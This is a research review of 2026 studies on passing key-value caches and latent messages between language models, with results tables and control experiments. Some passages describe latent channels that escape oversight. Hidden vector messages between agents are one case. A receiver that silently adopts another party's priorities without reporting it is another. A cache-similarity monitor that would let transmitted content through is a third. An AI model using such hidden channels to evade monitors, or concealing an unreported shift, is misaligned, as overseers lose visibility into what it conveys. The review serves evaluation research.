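Dery and colleagues train the adapters on the task itself. The sender reads the first 128 tokens of a text, its cache passes through both adapters, and the receiver predicts the rest. Also training the adapters to reproduce the receiver's cache made the predictions worse. Between two English models, the loss rose from 3.41 to 3.63 in one direction and to 3.53 in the other.

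They trained their own models, which have 100 to 400 million parameters and share a vocabulary. The table shows the prediction loss (lower is better) of two 200-million-parameter models that differ only in their random starting weights.

| Source of the receiver's cache | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own prefill | 3.089 | 3.117 |
| Unconverted cache | 4.941 | 3.967 |
| Linear adapters, 269 million parameters | 3.090 | 3.110 |
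| Transformer adapters, 238 million parameters | 3.076 | 3.110 |
| Transformer adapters, 645 million parameters | 3.056 | 3.076 |

The receiver did slightly better with the adapters' translated cache than with its own. Dery and colleagues saw similar gains when they converted a model's own cache to the shared format and back, so the gains don't depend on a second model. The added network does some useful processing itself, as did the C2C fuser trained on a copy of the receiver.

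The best evidence for a shared format comes from adding a fourth model to the existing three. The researchers trained its two adapters using only models 2 and 3 as partners, yet translation between models 4 and 1 worked almost as well as on the routes used in training.

They also transferred soft prompts, which are trained vectors placed before a text to make a model perform a task. After they trained the adapters further on about 5,800 such tasks, a soft prompt learned for one model worked far better in another than an untrained one, though not quite as well as one learned directly for that second model.

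Twenty adapters do not necessarily require less storage or computation than ninety bridges. Each adapter was about a quarter the size of its model. At that ratio, an adapter for a model with 14 billion parameters would have 3.5 billion, about twice as many as the average ridge map, so the shared format would save storage only with more than five models. Running two such adapters over a long history would also take about half as much computation as rereading it.

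It is still unclear whether the shared format works for larger models. Lee and colleagues tried it as a baseline on models with three to four billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0% even with a cache from a copy of itself. Translating between copies should be the easiest case, so their adapters probably failed to train, and the result is weak evidence about the format itself.

### Compressed latents and running states

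All the bridges above translate ordinary keys and values, but developers of the newest open models are moving away from caching these. Kvedaras and Rasymas looked at seven widely downloaded families of open models in November 2026 and found that, within a year, all but Meta's had changed what their latest model caches.

Some layers now store one compressed vector per token, a *latent*, from which the model reconstructs the keys and values of every head. In the Kimi models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a latent and its position key together have 576 numbers. Other layers store nothing per token and keep a *running state*, a matrix for each head that changes with every token. In simplified form,

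$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top ,$$

where $\alpha_t$ controls how quickly old content fades. The state has the same size after ten tokens as after ten thousand, and nobody can separate it into tokens again. A bridge that works token by token cannot produce it.

The researchers translate latents with a linear map per layer, followed by self-distillation. For running states, the method depends on the sender. If the two models' states have the same shape, the researchers copy the sender's state $S$ and correct it with two fitted matrices, $\hat S = A S B$. This form makes sense because each term of $S$ is a key times a value, $k v^\top$. If the receiver's keys are $A k$ and its values are $B^\top v$, their product is $A\,k v^\top B$.

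If the sender has no running states, the bridge predicts the input each of the receiver's layers would have received for every token, and the receiver updates its own state from these predictions. In the table, each pair of figures gives the result with the translated cache first and with the receiver's own cache second. The speed-up is the time to the first token when the receiver processes the text itself, divided by the time with a translated cache.

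| Sender → receiver | ARC-Challenge (%) | Chat score (of 10) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B → Qwen3.8-27B | 97.7 / 96.7 | 5.5 / 5.5 | 46.8 at 64,000 tokens |
| Qwen3.8-27B → Qwen3.5-27B | 96.0 / 97.3 | 5.6 / 5.4 | Not measured |
| Kimi-Linear-48B → Kimi-VL-A3B | 85.0 / 88.3 | 4.2 / 4.3 | 18.7 at 64,000 tokens |
| Kimi-VL-A3B → Kimi-Linear-48B | 85.0 / 90.0 | 5.2 / 6.0 | 3.8 at 32,000 tokens |

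Transfer between the two Qwen generations, whose caches have identical shapes, gave nearly the same results as rereading. The last row is the hardest case, because Kimi-VL has only latents and Kimi-Linear has running states in 20 of its 27 layers. The speed-up is also smaller there, because building the states takes longer as the text grows, and because Kimi-Linear uses only three billion of its parameters per token, so rereading takes little compute.

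In this direction, the first version of the bridge could not pass on exact details. When asked for a six-digit access code from the text, the receiver got about 60% of the digits right but the whole code in only 9 of 100 cases. After the researchers also gave the bridge the identity of every token, the receiver recalled 99 of 100 codes. In Kimi-VL, the first layer's latent depends only on the token, so the bridge can identify each token by finding its latent in a list covering all 163,840 vocabulary entries. A serving system that still has the text could supply the tokens directly.

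The copied states also seem to have carried some of the sender's behaviour. With a cache from Qwen3.8, Qwen3.5 refused to reveal 6 of 100 access codes on the grounds that they were sensitive. Working alone, Qwen3.8 refused 2 and Qwen3.5 refused none. The refusals recurred when the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds. The effect is small and comes from one pair of models, but it matters for services that rely on a particular model's refusals, because neither accuracy on other tests nor KL divergence revealed it.

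KL divergence barely reflected a larger failure in an experiment with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, whose attention layers first select a few thousand tokens to attend to. Replacing the model's translated running state with an empty one raised the divergence only from 0.06 to 0.08, but cut recall of the codes from 86% to 13%. The codes make up very little of the training text, so losing them hardly changes the average divergence.

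### Production use

None of these papers reports a production service that translates caches between separately trained models. Heo and colleagues timed their maps on synthetic inputs, and Kvedaras and Rasymas measured theirs in a research library and keep their code in internal repositories. Liu and colleagues came closest with DroidSpeak, which they built into vLLM and LMCache, two widely used serving tools. They report that it "has been tested in enterprise settings", but it shares caches only between fine-tuned versions of one model. The prompt caching that OpenAI and Anthropic sell also reuses a cache only within a single model. A company could still be using translation internally without publishing anything about it.

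## July and August 2026: testing whether the receiver uses the message

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a message carried any information about the question from one model to the other. A message can make the receiver more accurate even if the receiver uses none of its content, for example by leading it to answer in the expected format. It can also disturb a receiver that would have answered correctly without it.

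To test whether the receiver uses the message, researchers change only the cache it gets and keep the receiver, its prompt and its settings fixed. Zhang and Emu did this with the published system LatentMAS in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* in July 2026. A larger study by Jiaming Cheng, Subhransu Das and Rajiv Ramnath, *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, followed in August and covered LatentMAS and two other published systems, KVComm and Cache-to-Cache (C2C).

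### What to put in place of the right cache

The most informative replacement is a cache from another question, the mismatched-cache control. Cheng and colleagues shuffle the caches within each batch of 20 questions so that no question keeps its own. The receiver gets exactly the same caches as before, only for different questions, so any change in accuracy must come from the match between cache and question. If $A$ stands for the receiver's accuracy, the total effect of a message splits into two parts:

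$$A_{\text{right}} - A_{\text{none}} = (A_{\text{wrong}} - A_{\text{none}}) + (A_{\text{right}} - A_{\text{wrong}}).$$

Suppose a receiver scores 60% without a cache, 68% with the wrong cache and 70% with the right one. Eight points of the ten-point gain come from having any cache, and only two come from having the right one.

A zeroed cache has the right length but no content. It differs from having no cache because a key of zeros gets an attention score of 0, which softmax turns into a positive weight. If one real token has a score of 5 and there are 500 zeroed entries, the real token keeps 23% of the attention. With a score of 10, it keeps 98%. Zeroing may therefore severely impair one model and barely affect another.

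A random cache contains noise with the same mean and spread as the real one. It shows whether the receiver attends to the cache at all, but gives little evidence about whether the receiver uses the content, since noise can make a model incoherent. The receiver can also make a cache itself from the same question, which tests whether a separate sender is needed.

### Two opposing effects in a small difference

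Zhang and Emu define five measures, three of which come from earlier research on communication between neural networks.

| Measure | What it compares | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Positive signalling | The message and whether the sender's own answer was correct | Whether the message holds information about the sender |
| Positive listening | The receiver's predictions with the message and without one | Whether the message affects the receiver at all |
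| Causal influence of communication | The receiver's predictions with the right message and with one from another question | Whether it matters which message arrives |
| Content-attributable gain | Accuracy with the right message and with one from another question | Whether content about this question helps |
| Self-substitution gap | Accuracy with the sender's message and with one the receiver made itself | Whether a separate sender helps |

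A receiver may not use a message even if it carries information about the sender (positive signalling), and a message can change the receiver's predictions a lot without improving its answers. Zhang and Emu define a probe for positive signalling but report no results from it, so they don't establish whether one can tell from a LatentMAS cache that its sender got the answer right.

For the other measures, they gave each question its own message, no message, a self-made message and four messages of similar length from other questions. On GSM8K, the right message changed Qwen3-4B's accuracy by one percentage point:

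$$-1.00 = -6.17 + 5.17.$$

A message from another problem lowered the receiver's score by 6.17 points, and replacing it with the correct message raised the score by 5.17. Both 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. A researcher who compared only the correct message with no message would have concluded that the channel had almost no effect.

With Qwen3-8B, both parts changed sign:

$$+1.67 = +3.96 - 2.29.$$

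The sample is too small to conclude, as the results suggest, that the larger model benefits from having a message but does better with one about a different problem. The 4B result comes from 100 problems answered three times each. The 8B result comes from 60 problems answered twice each, so that model's overall gain is two answers out of 120.

The samples for MATH-500 are smaller still, with 60 problems for the 4B model and 40 for the 8B model, each answered once. The right message raised the 4B model's accuracy by 15.00 points, while a message from another problem raised it by 8.33. For the 8B model, the gains were 10.00 and 8.13 points. Zhang and Emu ran the models in thinking mode with a limit of 2,048 tokens and counted missing answers as wrong. Any message that shortened the reasoning could therefore have raised accuracy by letting the receiver finish within the limit.

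On MATH-500, the 8B receiver scored 10 points higher with the sender's message than with one it made itself, which helped no more than having no message. Yet a message about a different problem raised the score by 8 points. Zhang and Emu conclude that a separate agent can help even when the content of its message adds little. In LatentMAS, however, that agent is a copy of the receiver in another role, and the 10-point difference amounts to four problems. On GSM8K, the 4B receiver scored 2 points higher with its own message than with the sender's, a difference that could be due to chance.

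The study shows that a single accuracy figure can mask separate effects, but it rarely measures those effects precisely. Zhang and Emu set a one-point margin for calling an effect negligible, and none of the GSM8K or MATH-500 results for the effects of message content or a separate sender met it.

### Facts that only the sender has

When a wrong cache works as well as the right one, the channel may be failing, or the receiver may not need the cache. Cheng and colleagues separated these possibilities by testing the receiver on invented facts. The sender reads four lines such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel", in which the name and the signal word are random seven-letter strings. The receiver reads only a query that gives one signal word and asks which of four names, labelled A to D, goes with it. It cannot have learned the answer in training, so it has to use the cache or guess.

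With LatentMAS and Qwen3-8B, the receiver answered all 500 queries correctly in each of three runs. When the sender had read facts of the same form that did not answer the query, the receiver got 126, 122 and 117 right, about the 25% expected from guessing. When the sender had read the relevant facts, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B and Microsoft's phi-4 also scored above 99%, and Mistral-Nemo-12B scored 85%. Qwen3-8B again answered every query correctly when the researchers put the facts into short prose paragraphs.

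Qwen3-8B scored only 11% when given the cache from another query, and about 64% of its answers matched the correct letter for that other query. The receiver was therefore using the cache even when its content was misleading.

These results show that one copy of a model can get information from another copy's cache, as expected when both have the same weights. They are weaker evidence that LatentMAS's gains come from "latent thoughts", as its paper claims, because the cache also contains the sender's prompt, including the facts. In a variant of LatentMAS that passes on only the newest latent thoughts, accuracy fell to about 3.5%, whether the receiver got the right cache or a wrong one. This suggests that the receiver had been getting the facts from the prompt's entries in the cache. But only about 19% of this variant's answers were readable, so the missing entries may also have disrupted the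 receiver in other ways.

The latent thoughts caused a different problem in Llama-3.2-3B. The model wrote coherent text when it received a cache without them, but a single latent thought per agent made its output incoherent. LatentMAS had shrunk the hidden states by a factor of about 83 before feeding them back. A similar problem may explain LatentMAS's poor results with OLMo3 in the StateBridge experiments.

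### Equivalence tests on ordinary benchmarks

Cheng and colleagues then ran LatentMAS on GSM8K, ARC-Challenge and MedQA, where the receiver can read the question itself. They expected little difference between right and wrong caches, but a small study can easily miss a difference that exists.

They therefore used an equivalence test. Before seeing the results, they chose a margin of 2.8 percentage points, based on the average gain of 2.8% that Zou and colleagues report for LatentMAS over agents that exchange text. To show equivalence, the test must reject two hypotheses: that the right cache is better by at least the margin, and that it is worse by at least that much. Without a correction for multiple tests, this means checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −2.8 and +2.8 points.

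For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, the differences between the right and wrong caches in five runs of 500 problems were +0.4, +1.0, −1.6, +0.6 and −0.4 points. Their mean is 0 and its standard error is 0.46, so the interval is

$$0 \pm 2.13 \times 0.46 = \pm 0.98,$$

well inside the margin. The next table gives accuracy in per cent. Cheng and colleagues ran the condition without a cache only for the two smaller Qwen3 models.

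| Model and test | No cache | Right cache | Wrong cache | Right minus wrong, with 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 92.4 | 90.8 | 89.2 | +1.52 (+1.08 to +1.96) |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 95.6 | 88.3 | 88.1 | +0.20 (−1.19 to +1.59) |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 93.0 | 93.7 | 93.7 | 0.00 (−0.98 to +0.98) |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 96.6 | 96.6 | 97.0 | −0.36 (−1.08 to +0.36) |
| Qwen3-8B, MedQA | 64.2 | 75.2 | 74.8 | +0.40 (−1.34 to +2.14) |
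| Qwen3-14B, GSM8K | – | 93.6 | 94.0 | −0.44 (−1.06 to +0.18) |
| Qwen3-14B, ARC-Challenge | – | 96.4 | 96.4 | −0.04 (−0.66 to +0.58) |

All seven tests established equivalence within 2.8 points. For Mistral-Nemo-12B, scores were about one point higher with the wrong cache on both GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, but the intervals were wider and the corrected tests did not establish equivalence.

The margin is generous because the 2.8% gain is an average over nine benchmarks, while the gains Zou and colleagues report on these seven combinations of model and test range from −1.6 to +2.3 points. Only four of the seven intervals would fit within a margin of 1.5 points, and only two within one point. The tests therefore rule out a large benefit from the right cache but not a small one, and there is probably a small benefit with Qwen3-4B on GSM8K.

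The intervals also cover only the randomness in the receiver's answers. Every run used the same questions, and those for GSM8K and ARC-Challenge came from the training splits, which the models may have been trained on. On 500 GSM8K test problems, the receiver scored 0.64 points lower with the right cache than with a wrong one, so memorisation probably doesn't explain the result. The programming test MBPP+, where LatentMAS gained most consistently, has too few problems for this design, so the effect there remains untested.

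The larger samples also clarify Zhang and Emu's GSM8K results. In the same decomposition, Cheng and colleagues' figures are

$$-1.60 = -3.12 + 1.52 \quad\text{for Qwen3-4B}, \qquad +0.64 = +0.64 + 0.00 \quad\text{for Qwen3-8B}.$$

In both studies, a wrong cache harms the 4B model more than the right one does. The larger study finds smaller effects for this model and does not reproduce the 8B model's apparent preference for a wrong message.

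Either cache lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge by more than 7 points and raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MedQA by more than 10 points. Much of the MedQA gain may come from the format of the answers. Without a cache, 554 of 2,500 responses had no recognisable answer, compared with 34 with the right cache. Among responses with a recognisable answer, the receiver was correct 82% of the time without a cache and 76% with the right one. These percentages are not evidence that the cache supplied medical knowledge. They don't show that it did harm either, because harder questions may have gone unanswered more often.

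The same experiments show why zeroed and random caches are poor substitutes for a wrong cache. Random caches reduced accuracy to nearly zero in every test. Zeroed caches hardly affected the Qwen3 models on GSM8K but cut Mistral-Nemo-12B's accuracy from 79% to about 1%. A study using only those two controls could have reported a large benefit from the right cache even where a wrong cache worked just as well.

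### KVComm and Cache-to-Cache with private facts

A channel can fail even when the receiver needs the message. Cheng and colleagues also tested KVComm and C2C on the invented facts, with Qwen3-8B as the receiver. The sender was another copy of Qwen3-8B for KVComm and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for C2C, which used the fuser that Fu and colleagues had released for this pair. The table gives the percentage of correct answers over three runs.

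| System | Right cache | Cache from another query | Irrelevant facts | Zeroed cache | Facts as text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100.0 | 11.1 | 24.3 | 1.8 | 100.0 |
| KVComm | 31.6 | 22.6 | 23.8 | 24.3 | 99.8 |
| C2C | 23.0 | 22.7 | 21.3 | 6.0 | 99.8 |

KVComm passed on some of the facts. In every run, the right cache scored 6 to 11 points higher than every control, but far lower than giving the receiver the facts as text. The researchers sent the cache from 11 of the 36 layers, following the released code's 30% setting. A larger share might have worked better, as it did for Qwen2.5-7B in Shi and colleagues' HotpotQA experiments.

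C2C showed no detectable transfer of the facts the sender had read. In the three runs, the receiver answered 114, 114 and 117 of 500 queries correctly with the right cache and 104, 111 and 126 with a wrong one. Zeroing the fuser's output lowered accuracy to 6%, so the output clearly affected the receiver's answers.

Fu and colleagues trained the fuser only on prompts given to both models, so its training didn't include private facts, meaning those given to only one model. Its failure on private facts doesn't show whether it passes on anything useful when both models are given the question.

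Cheng and colleagues likewise limit their claim to private facts of this kind, and say it does not show that C2C's benchmark gains are spurious. They tested only one released version of each system and do not treat the results as a ranking of the three designs. Fu and colleagues published only one result for this pair of models, a small gain on MMLU-Redux, and used a much smaller receiver in their main experiments. Although three runs can reveal a difference, they can't rule one out.

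A further experiment ruled out the explanation that lists of random strings were too unfamiliar for the fuser, which had learned from ordinary language. When the facts were written in prose, the receiver got 60, 56 and 64 answers right with the right cache and 61, 57 and 51 with a wrong one. But only the sender had read the prose, so this experiment was also outside the fuser's training.

### Cache-to-Cache on questions both models have read

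In September 2026, Wu and colleagues tested C2C under the conditions it was trained for. They used the released fuser with Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sender and Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver. They let both models read each benchmark question and replaced the sender's cache with one from a different question. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

| Test | Right cache minus no cache | Right cache minus wrong cache |
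|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | +12.29 | −0.47 |
| OpenBookQA | +13.40 | 0.00 |
| ARC-Challenge | +15.44 | +0.42 |

These results are stronger evidence against knowledge transfer than the results with private facts, because they concern the gains that Fu and colleagues reported. They are also consistent with the earlier comparison, in which a copy of the receiver produced most of C2C's gain.

Wu and colleagues also trained C2C fusers themselves and calculated 20 confidence intervals for the difference in scores between right and wrong caches, 13 of which included zero. A fuser from Llama-3.2-3B to Qwen2.5-0.5B did pass on some information, as the right cache raised scores by 1.1 to 2.8 points on three of five tests. Neither study reports testing the more elaborate fuser, C2C-C, so the most promising C2C result still lacks a wrong-cache control.

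Their own bridge, Draft-KV, passes the test. The sender writes a draft answer, and the bridge sends the draft's keys and values instead of the prompt's. With Qwen3-8B as the sender, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 78.0% on MMLU-Redux, compared with 36.4% when it received the message from another question and 37.5% with no message. When the researchers trained the same bridge on the prompt's cache, with Qwen3-1.7B as the sender, the scores were almost the same with the right message (43.6%) and the wrong one (43.5%). With drafts from that sender, the scores were 65.1% with the right message and 36.8% with the wrong one.

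The draft ends with the sender's chosen option, so the message contains an answer as well as an explanation. The sender also has to write the draft, which loses the main speed advantage of passing a cache. Sending the same Qwen3-8B drafts as text raised the receiver's accuracy to 72.1%, so most of the gain did not require a bridge.

### Damage from the wrong message

A large difference between right and wrong messages can also mislead, because part of it may be harm from the wrong one:

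$$A_{\text{right}} - A_{\text{wrong}} = (A_{\text{right}} - A_{\text{none}}) + (A_{\text{none}} - A_{\text{wrong}}).$$

In one of Wu and colleagues' HotpotQA experiments, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen2.5-0.5B each had half of the evidence. The receiver, Qwen2.5-0.5B, scored 32.3% alone, 21.9% with the right message and 14.5% with a wrong one. The right message beat the wrong one by 7.4 points but still lowered the receiver's score by 10.4 points.

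Training can enlarge this kind of gap. Wu and colleagues penalise the bridge during training when a wrong message makes the correct answer much less likely than it would be with no message. Removing this penalty widened the gap on ARC-Challenge from 45.9 to 47.0 points, even though accuracy with the right message fell slightly. Interlat's separation loss is more likely to inflate the gap because it rewards the gap directly.

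*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) offers a more specific test. It studies diffusion language models, which start with masked text and revise it repeatedly instead of writing one token after another. The researchers trained small adapters that turn one model's hidden states into four vectors of 128 numbers each and pass them to a copy of that model. In a task with invented facts, a small model scored 8.6% without a message, 72.9% with the right message and 9.3% with a message from another example. Zeroed, random and self-made messages also left accuracy near chance.

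The researchers then changed a single fact in the sender's context and left the receiver's context unchanged. In 72.9% of cases, the receiver switched to the answer that the new fact implied. In a harder task with a seven-billion-parameter model, it did so every time. Random disturbance would not produce the answer that matches the new fact, so these experiments are better evidence that content was transferred than a drop in accuracy alone.

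On QASC, where two copies of a model each had one of two science facts, accuracy was 72.6% without a message, 80.8% with the right message and 46.8% with a wrong one. Gazzaev and colleagues emphasise the 34.0-point difference between right and wrong messages, but most of it is harm from the wrong message (25.8 points) rather than benefit from the right one (8.2 points). They had trained the messages to preserve the letter of the correct answer, and took the wrong messages from questions whose correct answer had a different letter. A wrong message may therefore have steered the receiver towards a wrong option by giving it that option's letter.

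The results show that trained adapters can pass content between copies of a diffusion model, but they do not show that this would work between different models. Gazzaev and colleagues trained a new adapter for each task and found no benefit when they reused an adapter on another task without further training. They also did not compare their messages with text.

### Using a fact without knowing whose it is

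A receiver that passes all these tests may still misuse what it reads. *Mine or Yours?* (Xu, 2026) tested two copies of one model, each with private instructions for choosing a delivery service. In one example, the receiver was told to prefer reliability and its partner was told to prefer speed, and only the partner was told about a $6 surcharge on Thursdays. The receiver could then read the partner's cache, which was placed at the same token positions as its own.

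Both Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B gave the correct surcharge every time, so the content arrived. But when asked which priority they had been assigned at the start, they named the partner's in 49% of answers, the rate expected if they ignored whose priority was whose. This happened even though the partner's text named its owner. Neither model made this mistake when the partner instead sent a signed text message about its decision.

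Moving the cache in front of the receiver's own, as LatentMAS and KVComm do, reduced the error to 5% in Qwen but only to 43% in Llama. After the move, Qwen also attributed the partner's priority to the partner less often, so it did not become better at attributing the priorities.

Xu also tested whether the receiver could detect the link, using a copy of the receiver's own cache as the control. When asked whether another participant's memory had entered its own, the receiver answered yes about as often with this copy as with the partner's cache. An assistant that negotiates for one user and reads the other side's cache could therefore adopt the other side's priorities without reporting anything unusual, and a test of factual accuracy would not reveal the change.

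## October 2026: why a nearly identical cache can fail

Several of the bridges described so far learn to imitate the cache that the receiver would have computed itself, and their developers often report how similar the two caches are. In October 2026, Adam Deng, Shicheng Liu and Yada Zhu, of MIT and IBM Research, reported in *Close Enough is Nowhere Near* that a model can fail with a cache almost identical to its own and succeed with one that is slightly less similar.

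### A passage with the answer removed

The test uses 200 questions from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. Each answer is a phrase of at most four words from the passage. The receiver, Qwen2.5-1.5B, reads the passage with a blank in place of the answer, followed by the question. The researchers then change its cache and check whether the answer appears in the next eight tokens it writes.

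The receiver answers 18.0% of the questions correctly when it uses its own cache of the masked passage and 66.5% when it uses its own cache of the full passage. These scores are the floor and the reference for the test.

In the first experiment, the researchers either added random noise to the masked-passage cache or moved it towards the cache that the same model computes from the full passage. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

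| Change to the masked-passage cache | Cosine with the original | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 18.0% |
| Noise | 0.9999 | 18.0% |
| Noise | 0.999 | 12.0% |
| Noise | 0.995 | 0.5% |
| Halfway to the full-passage cache | 0.9987 | 21.5% |
| Three-quarters of the way | 0.9971 | 32.5% |
| All the way | 0.9949 | 44.5% |

The last row falls short of 66.5% probably because the researchers changed only the positions where the two versions of the prompt line up.

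The paper emphasises that the genuine cache scored 89 times as high as a noisy one of about the same similarity. That ratio is misleading, because the noisy cache never contained the answer and could hardly have raised the receiver's score above its unaided 18%. Surprisingly, so little noise made the receiver fail nearly all the questions it could answer without help.

The two changes also affect different parts of the text. A token does not attend to later tokens, so every token before the blank has the same cache entry in both versions of the passage. The genuine cache therefore changes nothing before the blank, while the noise changes every entry. The beginning may matter most, because models direct much of their spare attention to the first token. In *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems* (2026), a study of memory hardware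 that slightly corrupts the cache, noise did the most damage at the start of the text and almost none in the middle. Adding noise only after the blank would show how much of the difference comes from leaving the beginning intact.

### A tenth of a vector's length

A cosine of 0.995 allows a larger change than it seems to. If noise moves a vector sideways by a share $r$ of its length, the cosine between the old vector and the new one is

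$$\cos = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}},$$

which is 0.995 when $r = 0.1$. The vector has turned by less than six degrees, but its tip has moved by a tenth of its length.

The researchers argue that such a change can make the cache fail because a token's share of attention depends on how its score compares with the other tokens' scores in the softmax. A small change in a key can reverse the order of those scores.

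Suppose the query is $(0, 3)$, the key for "Danube" is $(20, 1)$ and the key for "the" is $(20, 0)$. Without the division by $\sqrt d$, the scores are 3 and 0, and "Danube" gets 95% of the attention. If the key for "Danube" changes to $(20, -1)$, it moves by 2, a tenth of its length, and its cosine with the original key is 0.995. But its score drops to −3, and "Danube" gets 5% of the attention.

Other changes of the same size don't affect the attention weights. Moving the key to $(22, 1)$ leaves its score at 3, because the query's first number is 0. Moving both keys down by 2 lowers both scores by 6, so the weights stay the same. Cosine similarity doesn't distinguish between changes that affect the attention weights and changes that don't.

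Research on cache compression provides independent evidence for this. *HeadQ* (Ruiz Williams, 2026) stored the keys of six models at lower precision and measured how much their attention changed. This change had a rank correlation of only 0.03 to 0.38 with the raw error in the keys, compared with 0.70 to 0.997 for a measure based on errors in the attention scores. The second range is high partly because that measure is a mathematical approximation of the change in attention. The low correlations for raw error are more informative, and they come from realistic storage errors rather than noise added for a test.

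The example also suggests why random noise might be so harmful. Both keys contain the same large first number, which cancels out in the softmax, so the attention weights depend only on the small second number. Noise scaled to the full length of such keys can overwhelm the second number. This explanation is a guess, because *Close Enough is Nowhere Near* does not report how much the keys of Qwen2.5-1.5B have in common.

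### One damaged layer

In another experiment, the receiver started with its cache of the full passage, and the researchers damaged the keys in the first layer, the first two layers, and so on up to all 28. They did this either with noise or by replacing each key with the closest of 6,000 genuine keys collected from other passages for that layer. They set the noise so that both methods gave the same average cosine similarity to the original keys, 0.822.

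| Layers damaged | None | First | First 8 | First 16 | All 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 66.5% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Closest genuine keys | 66.5% | 69.5% | 61.5% | 30.0% | 0.0% |

Noise in one layer was enough to ruin the answers, even though the other 27 layers of the cache were exact. The researchers conclude that the failure doesn't come from small errors accumulating over many layers, although the errors did seem to accumulate when the keys were genuine.

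This result differs from the failure at cosine 0.995 because the damage is much greater. At a cosine of 0.822, the sideways displacement is 69% of the vector's length. The damage also always began with the first layer, and a smaller test on the masked passage, where the floor is 18%, suggests that this matters. Destroying either of the first two layers reduced accuracy to zero, but destroying layer 14 left it at 15.5% and destroying layer 27 left it at 25.0%. The researchers ran this test only once, on four layers, but it gives no reason to think that damage to a single layer would be fatal regardless of which layer it was.

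If competition between keys is the cause, damaged keys should do more harm than damaged values, which are used only after the softmax has set the attention weights. Each layer of this model stores 256 key numbers and 256 value numbers per token. Replacing 13 of the key numbers with noise reduced accuracy to 1.8%, while doing the same to 13 of the value numbers left it at 17.5%.

When damage is measured by cosine, however, the values look more fragile. In the same experiment, damaged values with a cosine of 0.9982 gave 2.8%, and damaged keys with a lower cosine of 0.9949 gave 12.8%. The claim that keys are more delicate therefore depends on measuring damage by how many numbers were damaged. The reversal is further evidence that cosine is a poor measure of harm.

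### Adding a cache instead of replacing one

The researchers next compared eight ways of constructing a replacement cache, from regression to selecting genuine keys. The best method used a large network for each layer and scored 20.0%, about the same as the floor. Among the methods that selected keys, the one with the highest cosine similarity, 0.880, scored zero.

They then let the receiver keep its cache of the masked passage and also attend to the sender's cache of the full passage. Accuracy rose to 55.5% without any training. Small trained changes to the receiver's query matrices raised it to 60.0%, and changes to its query, key and value matrices raised it to 69.5%, about the same as the reference. When the added caches lacked the answer, the receiver scored between 9.0% and 20.0%.

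Adding a cache is safer because the receiver's own entries remain intact. If $o_{\text{own}}$ is what an attention head would read from its own cache and $o_{\text{added}}$ what it would read from the other, its output is

$$o = (1-\beta)\,o_{\text{own}} + \beta\,o_{\text{added}},$$

where $\beta$ is the share of attention that goes to the added cache. The added keys can't change how the receiver divides the remaining attention among its own tokens. If they fit its queries badly and score low, $\beta$ is close to zero and the receiver reads almost what it would have read alone. A replaced cache leaves it nothing else to read.

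But foreign keys may also score high when they shouldn't, drawing attention away from the receiver's own keys. When four senders shared their caches and only one had read the right passage, accuracy without training was 15.5%, below the floor. With training, it was 55.0%, compared with 24.0% in the strongest control.

The researchers' design rule is more clear-cut than the comparison with replacement from which they draw it. The sender was a copy of the receiver, so replacing the receiver's whole cache with the sender's would have given the reference score of 66.5%, which is higher than the score from adding that cache before training. The eight methods failed because they constructed caches that the receiver could not use. Fu and colleagues' projection-only version of C2C failed in a similar way.

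Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026) found in *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* that addition can also fail when the sender has different weights. They trained the receiver with copies of itself as senders, then tested it with fine-tuned versions of the same model, again in groups of four. Accuracy was 55.0% with the instruction-tuned version, whose cache had a cosine similarity of 0.9994 with the receiver's own. It was 13.0% with the programming version (0.9933) and 10.0% with the mathematics version (0.9810), the latter no better than the controls.

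Caches from GPT-Neo-1.3B, a model from another family, gave at most 8.0%, and the control did just as well. That experiment used a simple projection fitted on 40 examples, so it doesn't show that addition must fail across families. Chen and colleagues' trained bridge passed content from Mistral-7B to Qwen3-4B while leaving the receiver's own prompt in place.

The same study tested hidden states, which enter a layer before the softmax. Overwriting the receiver's hidden states with the sender's at the position of the answer raised accuracy from 20.0% to 56.7% on 120 questions, without training. Deng and colleagues say that this matches the reference of 74.2%, which is the receiver's accuracy with the full passage (89 of 120 questions). They base this on the share of those 89 questions that the transplanted states recovered (66, which happens also to be 74.2%), rather than on the 56.7% accuracy.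 The experiment does show that hidden states can tolerate replacement if the system is told where to put them. The researchers found the position by comparing the masked and full texts, which a working system could not do.

### What a similarity score can't tell an auditor

An auditor can't tell from a similarity score whether a bridge works or what it conveys. A cache with a cosine similarity of 0.995 can disable the receiver, while genuine keys with a cosine similarity of 0.822 in the first eight layers barely affected it.

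In the first experiment, the caches of the masked and full passages have a cosine similarity of about 0.995, although only the full passage contains the answer. A monitor that compared a transmitted cache with an expected one and raised an alarm when the similarity fell below, say, 0.99 would have let the answer through. Masking the phrase changes only a few of the cache's numbers substantially, but the receiver needs those changes.

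Researchers therefore have to test a bridge on the receiver that will use it and include mismatched-cache controls. Similarity may still help developers find faults, especially if they measure it after attention, as Heo and colleagues did, rather than on the stored keys.

### How far the claim reaches

The paper defines a receiver's "tolerable set" as the caches that the receiver can read correctly. It claims that a replacement cache works only if it is in this set, which is true by definition. It also claims that the set is too narrow for methods built from the sender's side to reach, and this second claim could be wrong.

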